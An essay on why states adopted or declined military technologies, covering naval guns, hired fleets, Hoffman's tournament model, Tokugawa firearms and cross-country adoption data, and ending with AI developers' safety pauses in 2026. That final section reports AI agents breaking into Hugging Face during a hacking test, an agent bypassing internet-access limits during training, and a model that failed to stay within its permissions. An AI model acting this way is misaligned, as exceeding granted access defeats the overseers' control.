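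Most early buyers of cast-iron guns were merchants, because state navies distrusted iron. When Spanish officials seized 47 northern European merchant ships in Andalusian ports in 1585, they found 422 guns, more than 90 per cent of them cast iron. On 19 merchant ships that officials were refitting for war in 1582, all 65 of the king's guns were bronze, while 80 of the 248 privately owned guns were iron. Navies switched to iron mainly from the middle of the seventeenth century. In 1793, all but 25 of the Spanish navy's nearly 10,000 guns were iron.

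Cheap guns made the broadside ship much more powerful, because owners could afford to fill its sides. English shipwrights also reduced the high wooden "castles" at bow and stern and lengthened the gun deck. But broadside ships fired sideways, so a fleet heading straight for its enemy could hardly fire at it. Fleets solved this by sailing in single file, so that every ship had its side to the enemy. The English were the first to use this line of battle systematically, against the Dutch in 1653, about a century and a half after the first gunports. Similarly, factory owners had electric motors for decades before they rearranged their machines to make the most of them.

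### Why the galley remained a sound choice

Mediterranean states kept large galley fleets throughout the sixteenth century. John Guilmartin argued in *Gunpowder and Galleys* (1974) that it is a mistake to attribute this to conservatism. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* records that he attacked what he called the "Mahanian fallacy", named after Alfred Thayer Mahan, a late nineteenth-century American naval officer who taught that navies win by destroying the enemy's fleet and controlling the sea. Galleys could rarely control the sea because they had to land often for water. They worked together with fortified ports, bringing troops ashore, bombarding old town walls from close in and relieving besieged garrisons. They did this well in the Mediterranean, which had light summer winds and many harbours.

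Galleys also made good use of scarce guns. A galley crew could aim its one great bronze gun at any target by turning the vessel, whereas a broadside ship needed guns on both sides and could usually fire only half of them at one enemy. This advantage mattered less as iron guns became cheap.

At the same time, galleys became more expensive. Commanders wanted more guns in the bow, and the extra weight required more rowers. Venetian trials in the 1520s showed that a vessel 50 per cent heavier than another needed twice as many oarsmen to go as fast. Ordinary war galleys grew from at most 200 tonnes around 1550 to about 300 a century later, which by that rule would have doubled the number of rowers.

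Wages were rising too, so most fleets replaced free professional rowers with slaves and convicts, several to each large oar. Four men, only one of them skilled, did the work of three professionals. The slaves could not fight and needed guards. The larger crews needed more water, so galleys could not go as far between landings.

None of this had made galleys obsolete by 1571, when more than 200 of them fought on each side at Lepanto. The Christian fleet won, helped by six Venetian galleasses, which were larger, had both oars and sails, and carried many more guns. But Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, thinks the tactics resembled those of Roman galley fleets more than those the English used against the Spanish Armada in 1588. The Ottomans began building new galleys, and Venice made peace by recognising their gains in the eastern Mediterranean.

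The same state often chose different ships for different waters. France built sailing warships for the Atlantic while Louis XIV assembled the largest galley fleet in the Mediterranean. Russia built more than 400 galleys in the eighteenth century, when the power of a broadside was well known, because galleys were still useful along the shallow coasts of the Baltic. Robertson, an engineer in the Royal Navy, argued that galleys failed in the Atlantic because a sailing ship could run them down in any wind and because rowing was repugnant to the English temperament. The first reason is good, but the second is hard to reconcile with 1545, when English oared vessels, including 18 fast rowing barges, did well against the French near the Isle of Wight.

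### Five powers compared

Waters explain much of who adopted which kind of gunned ship, but the states also differed in their money, shipyards and foundries.

| | Main waters | Fleet | Main source of money | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | Mediterranean | Permanent galleys, and hired sailing ships from 1618 | Taxes and trade | Bronze, largely from its own foundries |
| Portugal | Atlantic and Indian Ocean | Armed sailing ships | Crown income from overseas trade | Home-made and imported |
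| England | Channel and Atlantic | A small royal fleet and armed merchant ships | Crown revenue and private owners | Its own iron guns from the 1540s |
| Ottoman Empire | Mediterranean and Red Sea | Large galley fleets, and later hired sailing ships | Taxes from a large empire | Its own foundries, with some hired Europeans |
| China | Its own coast and rivers | War junks, and in 1663 a hired Dutch squadron | Mostly land taxes | Its own foundries, with heavy guns kept ashore |

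Venice shows that strong naval institutions could be a poor guide to when a state would adopt the broadside ship. It had kept a permanent war fleet since 1301, and its state shipyard turned out 100 galleys in two months for the Lepanto campaign. Yet the yard built no large sailing warships for most of the sixteenth century. Venice hired armed Dutch and English merchantmen from 1618, and in 1667 it used an English ship as the model for its first ship of the line, a broadside warship strong enough for the line of battle. It then built 68 in fifty years. Given that output, Venice had probably waited because hired ships and its own galleys met its needs, rather than because it lacked the ability to organise the work.

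The contrast between Venice and the Ottomans also doesn't fit a story about inventive Europeans and conservative Asians. The Ottomans used guns by the 1380s. Their foundry in Istanbul employed German, French and Italian specialists in the 1540s, although most of its craftsmen were Muslims. In the seventeenth century, the Ottomans too hired Dutch and English warships. In 1695 the Turkish admiral commanded from a ship of the line, while his Venetian opponent still had to use a galley.

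Portugal had little choice but to use sailing ships, because the wealth it wanted lay beyond the Cape of Good Hope and a galley could not carry enough water for its rowers to cross an ocean. According to Peifer, Portuguese sailing ships armed with guns defeated a much larger Indian and Arab fleet in 1503. Such ships also helped Portugal take Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Portugal did this without making all its own guns. It later bought iron guns from English merchants for its ships on the India route, and after taking Goa, the Portuguese sent an Indian gunsmith to Portugal to teach his craft.

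England started late in both gun-making and ocean sailing. Henry VIII brought in foreign gun-founders and Italian shipwrights to catch up. England's lack of long-distance trade may have helped, because its builders could sacrifice cargo space for speed and guns. Spain, by contrast, needed ships that could both carry treasure and fight. It also spent most of its naval money on galleys until it made a truce with the Ottomans in 1580, after which it could afford more sailing warships for the Atlantic. Spain's administration was much the same before and after the truce, so the change of enemy helps explain the shift.

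Heavy guns also changed which kinds of state had the advantage, with opposite effects in the Mediterranean and the north. Venice and Genoa had long had cheap reserve navies because they could quickly turn their large merchant galleys into warships. Once heavy guns made fast, specialised galleys necessary, these republics had to pay for vessels that earned nothing in peacetime. Spain and the Ottoman Empire had far more taxpayers and could afford more of these galleys.

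In northern waters, by contrast, an ordinary cargo ship could carry heavy guns if carpenters strengthened the hull and cut gunports. A country with many merchant ships therefore had a navy in reserve. In 1536 the provincial assembly of Holland boasted that it gave Emperor Charles V more ships than the kings of Portugal, France and England had together. This advantage lasted until the 1650s, when fleets began fighting in line of battle and converted merchantmen proved too weak. The Dutch then began programmes for 60 purpose-built warships, and the size and reliability of a state's revenue mattered much more.

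### Hiring a navy

Cossart argues that hiring warships should not count as a failure for China, since historians do not count it as one for Venice. He is disputing a long tradition of equating a country's naval technology with what it can build for itself. He draws on research that describes European governments of the period as contractors, which bought or hired most of what they needed for war. More than half the ships in the Spanish Armada were merchant vessels that royal officials had requisitioned.

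His main example is a battle near Amoy, on the Chinese coast, in 1663. The Qing dynasty had recently conquered most of China and wanted to remove the Zheng, a family of merchant warlords loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty. Each side had hundreds of junks (Chinese sailing ships), and the Zheng were winning. Then 15 Dutch East India Company ships, fighting for the Qing, used their guns to scatter the Zheng fleet. The Dutch admiral, an Italian observer and the Qing commander all thought that the squadron could have faced the whole Zheng fleet alone.

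These were armed merchant ships, usually with at most 40 guns each, so the whole squadron probably had no more than 600. That was a minor force by European standards, with about an eighth of the 4,869 guns that the Dutch took into battle against England two years later. The Qing obtained it by offering the prospect of legal trade with China. The company also wanted revenge on the Zheng, who had just taken Taiwan from it.

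Asian rulers had been making such bargains for a century. The Ming let the Portuguese settle and trade at Macao in return for help against pirates. The Mughal Empire, which ruled much of India but had no imperial navy, made an agreement in 1624 requiring the English East India Company to assist ships from the port of Surat. When piracy worsened late in the seventeenth century, the Dutch, English and French companies had to escort Indian merchant ships.

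Hiring makes sense if a state seldom needs a fleet. Suppose keeping a fleet costs *F* a year and hiring one costs *h* in a year of war, with wars coming in a fraction *q* of years. Hiring is cheaper if

$$qh<F$$

A ruler who needs warships one year in ten, and pays three times a year's upkeep to hire them, saves 70 per cent of the cost of maintaining a fleet throughout. England faced hostile fleets much more often, so it could not have relied on hiring. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the supplier will refuse, or will attack the customer. The Mughals faced both risks, since the Europeans who protected their shipping also threatened to attack merchants who did not buy passes.

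Building a navy with heavy guns was harder than buying a few cannon. A Chinese military treatise of the 1560s warned that firing a five-pound ball from a war junk could rip the junk open and sink it. European ships commonly fired balls of up to 30 pounds, so matching them would have required new hulls as well as new guns. In the 1730s the Persian ruler Nader Shah tried to create his own navy and bought several ships from the English company. He struggled to find reliable crews, and in 1740 his sailors mutinied and killed their admiral, so he continued to hire European ships.

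Some Asian states did put heavy guns to sea. Korea used cannon on sturdy oared warships to defeat Japanese fleets in 1592. In the later seventeenth century, Oman built a fleet of Western-style ships that Europeans feared. Cossart thinks Oman did so because it could not hire European ships, and proposes that Asian states in general built their own fleets for this reason. This would explain why China, Japan and the Mughals made their own guns for use on land, where Europeans could supply only small numbers of soldiers, but often relied on foreigners at sea.

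The Zheng family does not fit that rule well. They built a squadron of European-style ships in the 1630s, but the Dutch burned it at anchor, and the family did not build another because the threat did not seem to justify the cost. By 1663 they were at war with the Dutch and could not hire them, yet they still fought in junks. Cossart presents his explanation as a hypothesis, and several of his clearest cases date from after 1650. The causation could also run the other way, with rulers hiring ships because they had never cared much about the sea.

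The hiring itself is well documented, and it weakens any ranking of states by the warships they built. The Qing used the technology effectively without building or copying it, but the skills stayed with the suppliers. Cossart concedes that Asian spending helped European shipbuilding and gun-making to develop, and in the nineteenth century Britain and France used much stronger navies against Asian states.

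### Hoffman's tournament

In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), the economic historian Philip Hoffman calls Western Europe's later dominance unexpected, given that the region was poor and politically weak in the early Middle Ages. Europe's constant wars, historians' usual explanation, are not enough to account for it, because India also had long periods of intense warfare and did not advance gunpowder technology as far. Hoffman's explanation, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), treats war as a tournament in which people improve weapons by using them.

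In the model, two rulers want a prize worth *P*, such as territory, trade or glory. Each must first pay a fixed cost *b* to be able to fight at all, for example by setting up a tax system, an army or dockyards. Each then chooses how much military effort *z* to make, at a cost of *c* per unit. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so the first ruler's expected payoff is

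$$P\,\frac{z_1}{z_1+z_2}-c_1z_1-b$$

Each ruler adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings. Solving for both together gives a total effort of

$$Z=\frac{P}{c_1+c_2}$$

and leaves the first ruler with

$$P\left(\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2-b$$

The second ruler's payoff has the same form, with the costs swapped. Two examples with a prize of 100 show how much the balance between rivals matters.

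| Unit costs | Total effort | Chance of winning | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50 | 50% each | 25 − *b* each |
| 1 and 3 | 25 | 75% and 25% | 56.25 − *b* and 6.25 − *b* |

If the fixed cost is 10, the equal rulers can each expect to gain 15, so they fight. In the unequal pair, the weaker ruler would lose 3.75 on average by fighting, so he stays out. The stronger ruler pays the fixed cost and takes the prize unopposed. Because they don't fight, neither learns to make better guns. With this prize and fixed cost, a ruler stays out once his unit cost is more than about 2.2 times his rival's.

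Learning also slows when a weak ruler does fight. At a fixed cost of 5, both rulers in the unequal pair fight, but they make half as much effort as the equal pair. If every unit of effort has the same small chance of producing an improvement, the unequal pair will find half as many improvements on average. At a fixed cost above 25, even equal rulers don't fight.

The model thus combines competition and institutions, which scholars usually treat as rival explanations. Competition improves gunpowder technology, but *c* depends largely on institutions, because a ruler who can tax and borrow easily can raise each unit of force with less money and less political difficulty. A review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, on the economic history site EH.net lists four conditions for sustained progress: frequent war, heavy spending on it, the use of gunpowder, and few obstacles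 to innovation. European rulers met them partly because they had short distances to cover and merchants who could help finance their wars.

China often did not meet the conditions for adopting heavy guns, because it usually had no neighbour of similar strength and its most dangerous enemies were nomads, against whom such guns were of little use. When the Ming and the Qing fought each other in the seventeenth century, both sides hurried to acquire heavy European-style cannon, which fits the theory well. The Ming obtained guns and gunners from Macao in the 1620s, and the Qing were casting large guns of their own in the 1630s.

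The model is less useful for prediction. Nobody can observe *b*, so a historian who already knows that a region fell behind can always suppose that its costs were high. The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, reads Hoffman as saying that Europe met the four conditions by historical accident. On that reading, Europe's lead came from its political institutions, which themselves owed much to luck.

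Hoffman's tournament is between rulers, but cast-iron guns improved mainly because merchants wanted cheap protection. That demand came partly from rulers' wars, which produced many of the pirates and privateers that merchants feared. Still, the money came from trade, and Cossart argues that the growth of European shipping did more for naval guns than rivalry between states. Total European merchant tonnage grew about 17-fold between 1500 and 1780.

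Rulers can also hire fleets, which complicates the model. If hiring a fleet lowers the ruler's unit cost from 3 to 1, his payoff rises from 6.25 − *b* to 25 − *b*, and total effort doubles. He may then enter a war that he would otherwise have avoided. But the crews and shipbuilders he hires gain much of the practical knowledge, and they can later sell it to his enemies.

### Cipolla and Sharman

The classic technological account is Carlo Cipolla's *Guns, Sails and Empires* (1965). Cipolla argued that the peoples of Atlantic Europe came to dominate the oceans because they replaced rowers with sails and many of their soldiers with guns, which let a small crew use great force far from home. His account is less deterministic than its reputation, because he did not think this dominance extended to land, where the Ottomans remained formidable, and he allowed that older habits of ramming and boarding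 slowed change outside Atlantic Europe.

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist Jason Sharman doubts that Europeans had any general military superiority over the large Asian and African states before the late eighteenth century. European expeditions were small, and many were run by companies or adventurers rather than royal armies. The expeditions survived by finding local allies and deferring to strong rulers, who mostly cared about land and saw little reason to fight over the sea.

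The evidence on land supports Sharman. The Ottomans crushed a Hungarian army at Mohács in 1526, Moroccan forces destroyed a Portuguese one in 1578, and before 1750 Europeans in Asia and Africa held little beyond coastal strongholds. The naval evidence supports Cipolla, and Cossart notes that even some critics of the idea of a European military revolution accept that Europeans had an advantage at sea. The Zheng still defeated the Dutch in other battles through numbers, leadership and clever tactics. But 15 merchant ships could not have changed the course of a battle between hundreds of junks if both sides' naval guns had been roughly equal.

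The difference between land and sea is also the best evidence against a purely institutional explanation. Chinese governments learned to make muskets and heavy cannon and reorganised their infantry around firearms, but left heavy guns off their ships. If their institutions had been generally rigid, they would have been held back on land too. Heavy ship guns needed different hulls and crews, and for most of the period China faced no naval threat that justified the expense.

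Sharman's other objection is to the theory that competition forces states to adopt what works. He thinks that states learn poorly from war, because a battle's outcome has many causes and the loser can easily draw the wrong lesson, and that states perish too rarely for selection to eliminate those that fail to adapt. The Dutch in the 1650s illustrate the first difficulty. They were expert sailors with every reason to learn, and in the summer of 1653 they lost about 50 ships in two defeats to the English line of battle. They concluded, correctly, that their ships were too weak, and built better ones. But they did not adopt the line until they had lost another great battle, off Lowestoft in 1665.

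## Can an actor decline a powerful technology?

The Dutch were slow to copy the English line of battle even after losing to it. An actor with no enemy in sight can wait much longer. Dafoe's claim that competition forces societies to adopt useful technologies is therefore of little use for forecasting unless we know roughly how strong the pressure is and how soon it takes effect. His main evidence is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (military rulers), who governed from 1603 until shortly before the Meiji Restoration of 1868.

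### Firearms under the Tokugawa

According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, though simpler handguns had reached Japan earlier. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. Japan was in a long civil war, and lords bought the new guns quickly. By the 1590s, gunners made up about 30 per cent of the army that invaded Korea.

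After winning the civil war, the Tokugawa tried to prevent another. From 1607 they required the gunsmiths of Nagahama, a leading centre of production, to get official permission before filling an order. They later paid these smiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they wouldn't be poor enough to sell in secret. The shoguns also restricted foreign trade and the building of ocean-going ships, and made the regional lords leave their families in the capital as hostages. Even so, smiths in the port of Sakai went from making about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, though they made far fewer by 1700.

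In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says Japan "sort of uninvented" firearms and returned to a samurai way of life. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships, two of them steamers, to demand that Japan open itself to trade. According to Dafoe, Perry gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, although historians still dispute whether the letter describing this is genuine. Perry promised to return with more ships, and did so the next year. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government under the Meiji emperor set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan could keep to its chosen path only as long as the Western powers left it alone.

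### Whether Japan gave up the gun

The story that Japan abandoned firearms comes largely from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) reports that historians of Japan have rejected this claim since the 1980s, though people on both sides of the American gun-control debate still repeat it.

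Part of the confusion comes from the "sword hunt" of 1588, when the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons. The first article of his order listed firearms, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords. Officials enforced it mostly to distinguish warriors from villagers.

Local records show that villagers kept many guns, mainly to hunt and protect their crops from boar and deer. In much of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

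Enomoto attributes the peace to controls on how people used guns. Villages kept track of who had each gun, and one village refused to let a man keep his because the villagers thought he was selfish. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither side would shoot at the other during a protest.

Japan did largely give up improving its guns. The flintlock, which struck its own spark instead of using a matchlock's burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. By then European armies had mostly switched to flintlocks, but Japanese warriors kept their matchlocks as heirlooms, ceremonial weapons and equipment for a martial art.

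This correction supports Dafoe's theory in one way. Guns spread quickly in Japan while lords were fighting one another, changed little after the fighting ended, and began to change again when foreign warships appeared. Hoffman's model of war as a tournament would predict much the same pattern.

But the correction also makes Japan a weaker example of refusal. The shoguns restricted guns because guns worked, and they wanted to decide who had them. They could safely let gun technology stagnate because they had ended the competition at home and the sea kept foreign rivals away. Japan therefore shows what happens when an actor faces no pressure to keep up, but not how long an actor can hold out under that pressure.

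The year 1842 is a fairer starting point than the closing of the country for measuring how long Japan declined the technology Perry brought. Perry's advantages were steam engines and heavy guns that fired explosive shells, and nobody could have bought a steamship in 1640. In 1842 Britain finished defeating China in a war in which it used steamers, and Sakuma Shōzan, a scholar of Western gunnery, judged the coastal defences of Japan's capital to be poor. In 1850 the Saga domain built a furnace for casting iron cannon, working from a Dutch manual. By this measure, Japan took 26 years, from 1842 to 1868, to go from a clear warning to a government committed to industry.

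The shoguns were slow to rearm the country in those years, partly because it meant arming the lords, some of whom were old enemies. After 1853 they had to allow it anyway. Two of the domains that bought Western weapons, Satsuma and Chōshū, then led the overthrow of the Tokugawa. The danger was real, so delay made sense for the shoguns even though it left Japan weaker.

### Why Japan caught up and Qing China did not

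The Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871, opened its first railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. It learned to use modern warships expertly before it could build the best ones itself. All four of its battleships at Tsushima, the decisive naval battle against Russia, came from British yards.

Many other threatened governments tried to do the same. In *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, the blogger Pseudoerasmus (2014) lists reforms in the Ottoman Empire, in Egypt under Sa'id Pasha, in Iran under Reza Shah and in China under the late Qing dynasty, and notes that only Japan combined far-reaching reform with sustained growth. So the threat alone can't explain Japan's success.

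The wish to modernise cannot explain why Japan developed ahead of its neighbours. The historian Peer Vries emphasises the Japanese state's desire to develop the country in *Averting a Great Divergence*. A reviewer on EH.net objects that officials elsewhere in Asia, including Li Hongzhang in China, wanted the same thing. Li helped to found arsenals and shipyards from the 1860s, and by 1894 his northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese navy.

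China's size offers a better explanation. Sng and Moriguchi, in *Asia's Little Divergence*, argue that the larger a country is, the harder it is for a ruler to monitor officials. Distant officials can overcharge taxpayers and keep the difference. To avoid ruining taxpayers, the ruler has to keep official taxes low and can afford only a small government. China had more than ten times Japan's population in 1850 and a far larger territory, so by this argument the Qing government was less able than Japan's to pay for reform even before the Western powers arrived.

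The two countries then responded differently to Western threats. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) argues that such threats give a small state a clear reason to centralise but make conflicting demands on a large one. In the 1870s, for instance, Qing officials argued over whether to spend scarce money on a navy against Japan and the Western powers or on an army to recover Xinjiang, thousands of miles inland. Japan's leaders had no comparable land frontier to defend.

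China's government had also come to depend on provincial leaders, who had raised many of the armies that put down the Taiping rebellion of 1850–64. These leaders ran much of the new industry, as well as separate fleets. When Japan attacked in 1894, the southern fleets mostly stayed out of the war and the northern fleet lost. China had bought modern ships but could not use them as one navy. It then had to pay Japan an indemnity worth more than twice its government's annual revenue. Dafoe's theory predicts this kind of transfer from laggard to adopter.

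Size can't be the whole explanation, because Egypt and Iran had far fewer people than Japan and did not catch up either. Egypt borrowed heavily in Europe, and Britain occupied it in 1882. Japan's reformers also inherited advantages. The EH.net review credits Vries with showing how far Tokugawa achievements prepared the way for the Meiji government. The long peace that left Japan with outdated guns had also given it busy markets and many literate people.

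### Whether rivalry speeds up adoption everywhere

A handful of famous cases can't show how strong competitive pressure usually is. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Ulvund Solstad looked for its effect in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. They wanted to know why, in some periods, many countries take up many technologies unusually fast.

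They begin with a model of a government that must decide how much to support a new technology, *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Established firms lose from the technology and offer the government money or votes to hold it back. Consumers gain from it and offer support for letting it in. All of them also lose if the country loses a dispute with a foreign rival, and technology makes losing less likely. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

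$$3V(s;\tau)+g_f(s)+g_c(s)$$

Here *g*_f is the firms' loss, *g*_c is the consumers' gain, and *V* is what each party expects from foreign disputes. *V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all care about it. The term *τ* measures international competition, which rises when disputes are more likely and when rivals are closer in strength. A little more technology would often change the result of a dispute between closely matched rivals, but rarely one between very unequal rivals, where the weaker side usually backs down. More competition therefore makes the government more willing to overrule the firms and the firms less inclined to resist.

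To measure competition, Milner and Solstad use an index of how concentrated power is among states. It starts from each state's average share, *π*, of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. With *n* states, the index is

$$\text{Concentration}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_i^2-\frac{1}{n}}{1-\frac{1}{n}}}$$

Five equally strong states would score 0. If one of the five had 60 per cent of the power and the others 10 per cent each, they would score 0.5. A single state with all the power would score 1. The actual index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42, and Milner and Solstad treat low values as signs of strong competition.

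They then followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones, lorries, tractors, electricity and computers. They extended an existing data set by about 16,000 observations and measured how fast each technology's use per person grew each year in each country. They stopped counting a technology once it was going out of use, so a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones would not appear technologically backward.

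Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of 0.04 in the index of power concentration, about one standard deviation, was associated with a rise in the average growth of use per person from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. At the higher rate, use doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. The estimated effect was larger than the effect of civil or interstate war, or of a similar-sized change in how democratic a country was.

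The size of the effect depends on the countries and technologies in the sample. Multiplying the coefficients in the *Online Appendix* by the same 0.04 fall gives these figures.

| Sample | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|
| All countries and technologies | 1.3 |
| Major powers only | 1.1 |
| Minor powers only | 1.4 |
| Without communication technologies | 0.8 |
| Without transport other than rail | 1.9 |
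| Without televisions and cash machines | 1.6 |

The last row is the most interesting for the theory because televisions and cash machines are of little use in a conflict. If fear of rivals drives adoption, leaving them out should strengthen the result, and it did. The effect also held when Milner and Solstad left a country's own power out of the index, removed iron, steel and energy from it, or controlled for the Cold War and the pace of invention. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

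The evidence is still weaker than the sample of more than 80,000 observations suggests. Every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so the main variable has fewer than 200 separate values, and these change slowly from year to year. Milner and Solstad allow for correlated errors within each country's record for a technology, but not for events that affect all countries in the same year, which probably makes the country-level estimate look more precise than it is.

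Their worldwide test, with one observation for each of 188 years, avoids this problem. Concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption. But one of their two alternative measures, the number of possible winning coalitions among great powers, no longer helps explain the pace once they allow for the world's average level of democracy. The immediate effect of concentration also shrinks to about a fifth of its size once they include the previous year's pace, though the effect would build up again over several years if the shift in power lasted.

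Milner and Solstad say they are not trying to explain why some countries adopt faster than others. Their main variable, the distribution of world power, could not explain this, because it was the same for Japan and China in 1876, when Japan already had a railway and China was only getting its first. British merchants opened that line near Shanghai, and Chinese officials bought it in 1877 and tore it up. Milner and Solstad also include one measure of local danger, the change in military spending by neighbours and by great powers, weighted by distance. Higher spending went with faster adoption, but the effect was small.

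A case study of Swedish railways shows how the threat of war might lead a country to adopt a technology it had resisted. By 1853 Sweden's parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Parliament approved the money soon after the Crimean War broke out. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways with fortifications. Politicians had known for years that railways could carry troops, so new information about the technology can't explain the change. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways.

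The war also pushed up prices for Swedish exports such as grain and timber, which made railways more affordable. And Sweden's politicians were reacting to a particular war between nearby powers, whereas the index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. The case is better evidence that foreign danger can end a political deadlock than that politicians respond to the worldwide distribution of power.

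### Resistance at home

Like many others, Sweden's landowners tried to keep a new technology out. A new technology usually harms a few organised groups that can foresee the harm, while its benefits are uncertain and widely spread. The economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that the losers can't beat a better technology in the market, so they turn to governments.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn tried to measure how much lobbies affect the spread of technologies. They looked at technologies that compete with an older one, since somebody has a reason to block these. Milner and Solstad quote their estimate that the effect of lobbies equals half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. The estimate may not apply to a technology with no established rival. It also comes from differences in countries' institutions, which affect much besides lobbying.

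The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor combines domestic resistance and foreign danger in what he calls creative insecurity. As Milner and Solstad describe it, a government backs new technology when threats from abroad outweigh the dangers it faces at home. Taylor wrote mainly about innovation, but the idea also fits adoption well. Until 1853, the Tokugawa had more to fear from Satsuma and Chōshū than from foreigners, but the balance then shifted quickly. The Qing court faced serious dangers both at home and from abroad. The foreign threat alone did not determine its choice, because reforms that would have strengthened it against foreigners could also strengthen provincial leaders.

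Taylor goes further and argues that competition, rather than any particular institutions or policies, causes innovation. China is a problem for this stronger claim because it lost one war after another and still fell behind. Testing the idea, like testing Dafoe's theory, requires a measurement independent of the outcome, such as how many troops a ruler keeps on the border and how many in his own cities.

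### AI developers in 2026

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) face both kinds of pressure. Rivals can take their customers, and safety failures can lead to lawsuits, new laws and protests from their own staff. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

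Anthropic's new rule closely fits forced competition, because it lets the company be cautious only when it would not lose its position by doing so. A developer three months ahead can stop for two months and still be first when it starts again, but one level with its rivals falls behind on the first day.

OpenAI's pauses had a different cause. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

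On 20 September another agent bypassed limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and their use with outside tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Eight days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

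Rivals did not wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though at first only for a restricted group. That summer, Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Both slowed down because of problems with their own systems, and none of the three companies is known to have stopped because a competitor did.

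A company's decision to shelve a model that does not stay within its limits is also weak evidence against the view that competition forces companies to release powerful models, because such a model may lose the company more money than it earns. A fair test would require estimating, before the company decides, how much customers would pay for the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explicitly described the problem of acting alone in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, which it could do without its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

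On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The Tokugawa shogunate could keep gun-making from advancing because it had authority over every lord who might want a better gun. Nobody has that authority over AI developers in both the United States and China, so a lasting slowdown would need an agreement that the main rivals accept and can verify.

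None of these companies has refused advanced AI. A refusal would mean forgoing a useful capability while competitors profited from it, with no plan to take it up later. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and its August pause ended within weeks. By early October, its September pause was too recent to show how long the company would stay paused while rivals gained customers. But a delay of a few weeks can affect who reaches a capability first as much as a refusal would, if the nearest rival is only a few weeks behind.

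## Who can build frontier AI, and how fast others catch up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. How long a lead lasts depends mainly on whether followers can copy the leader for much less than the leader spent.

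### Theories of catching up

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that countries which industrialise late have some advantages. They can buy the newest machines and skip the leader's failed experiments. They can also find substitutes for institutions they lack. Nineteenth-century Germany had less private capital than Britain, so its large banks financed heavy industry. In Russia, which had few such banks, the state used taxes to finance it.

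The economist Moses Abramovitz agreed in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) that a wide gap leaves a follower more to copy. But he thought a country could use the opportunity only if it had enough "social capability", by which he mainly meant technical skills and institutions that could finance and run large businesses. In his data on 16 industrial countries, those that started behind tended to grow faster, but they caught up most strongly after the Second World War.

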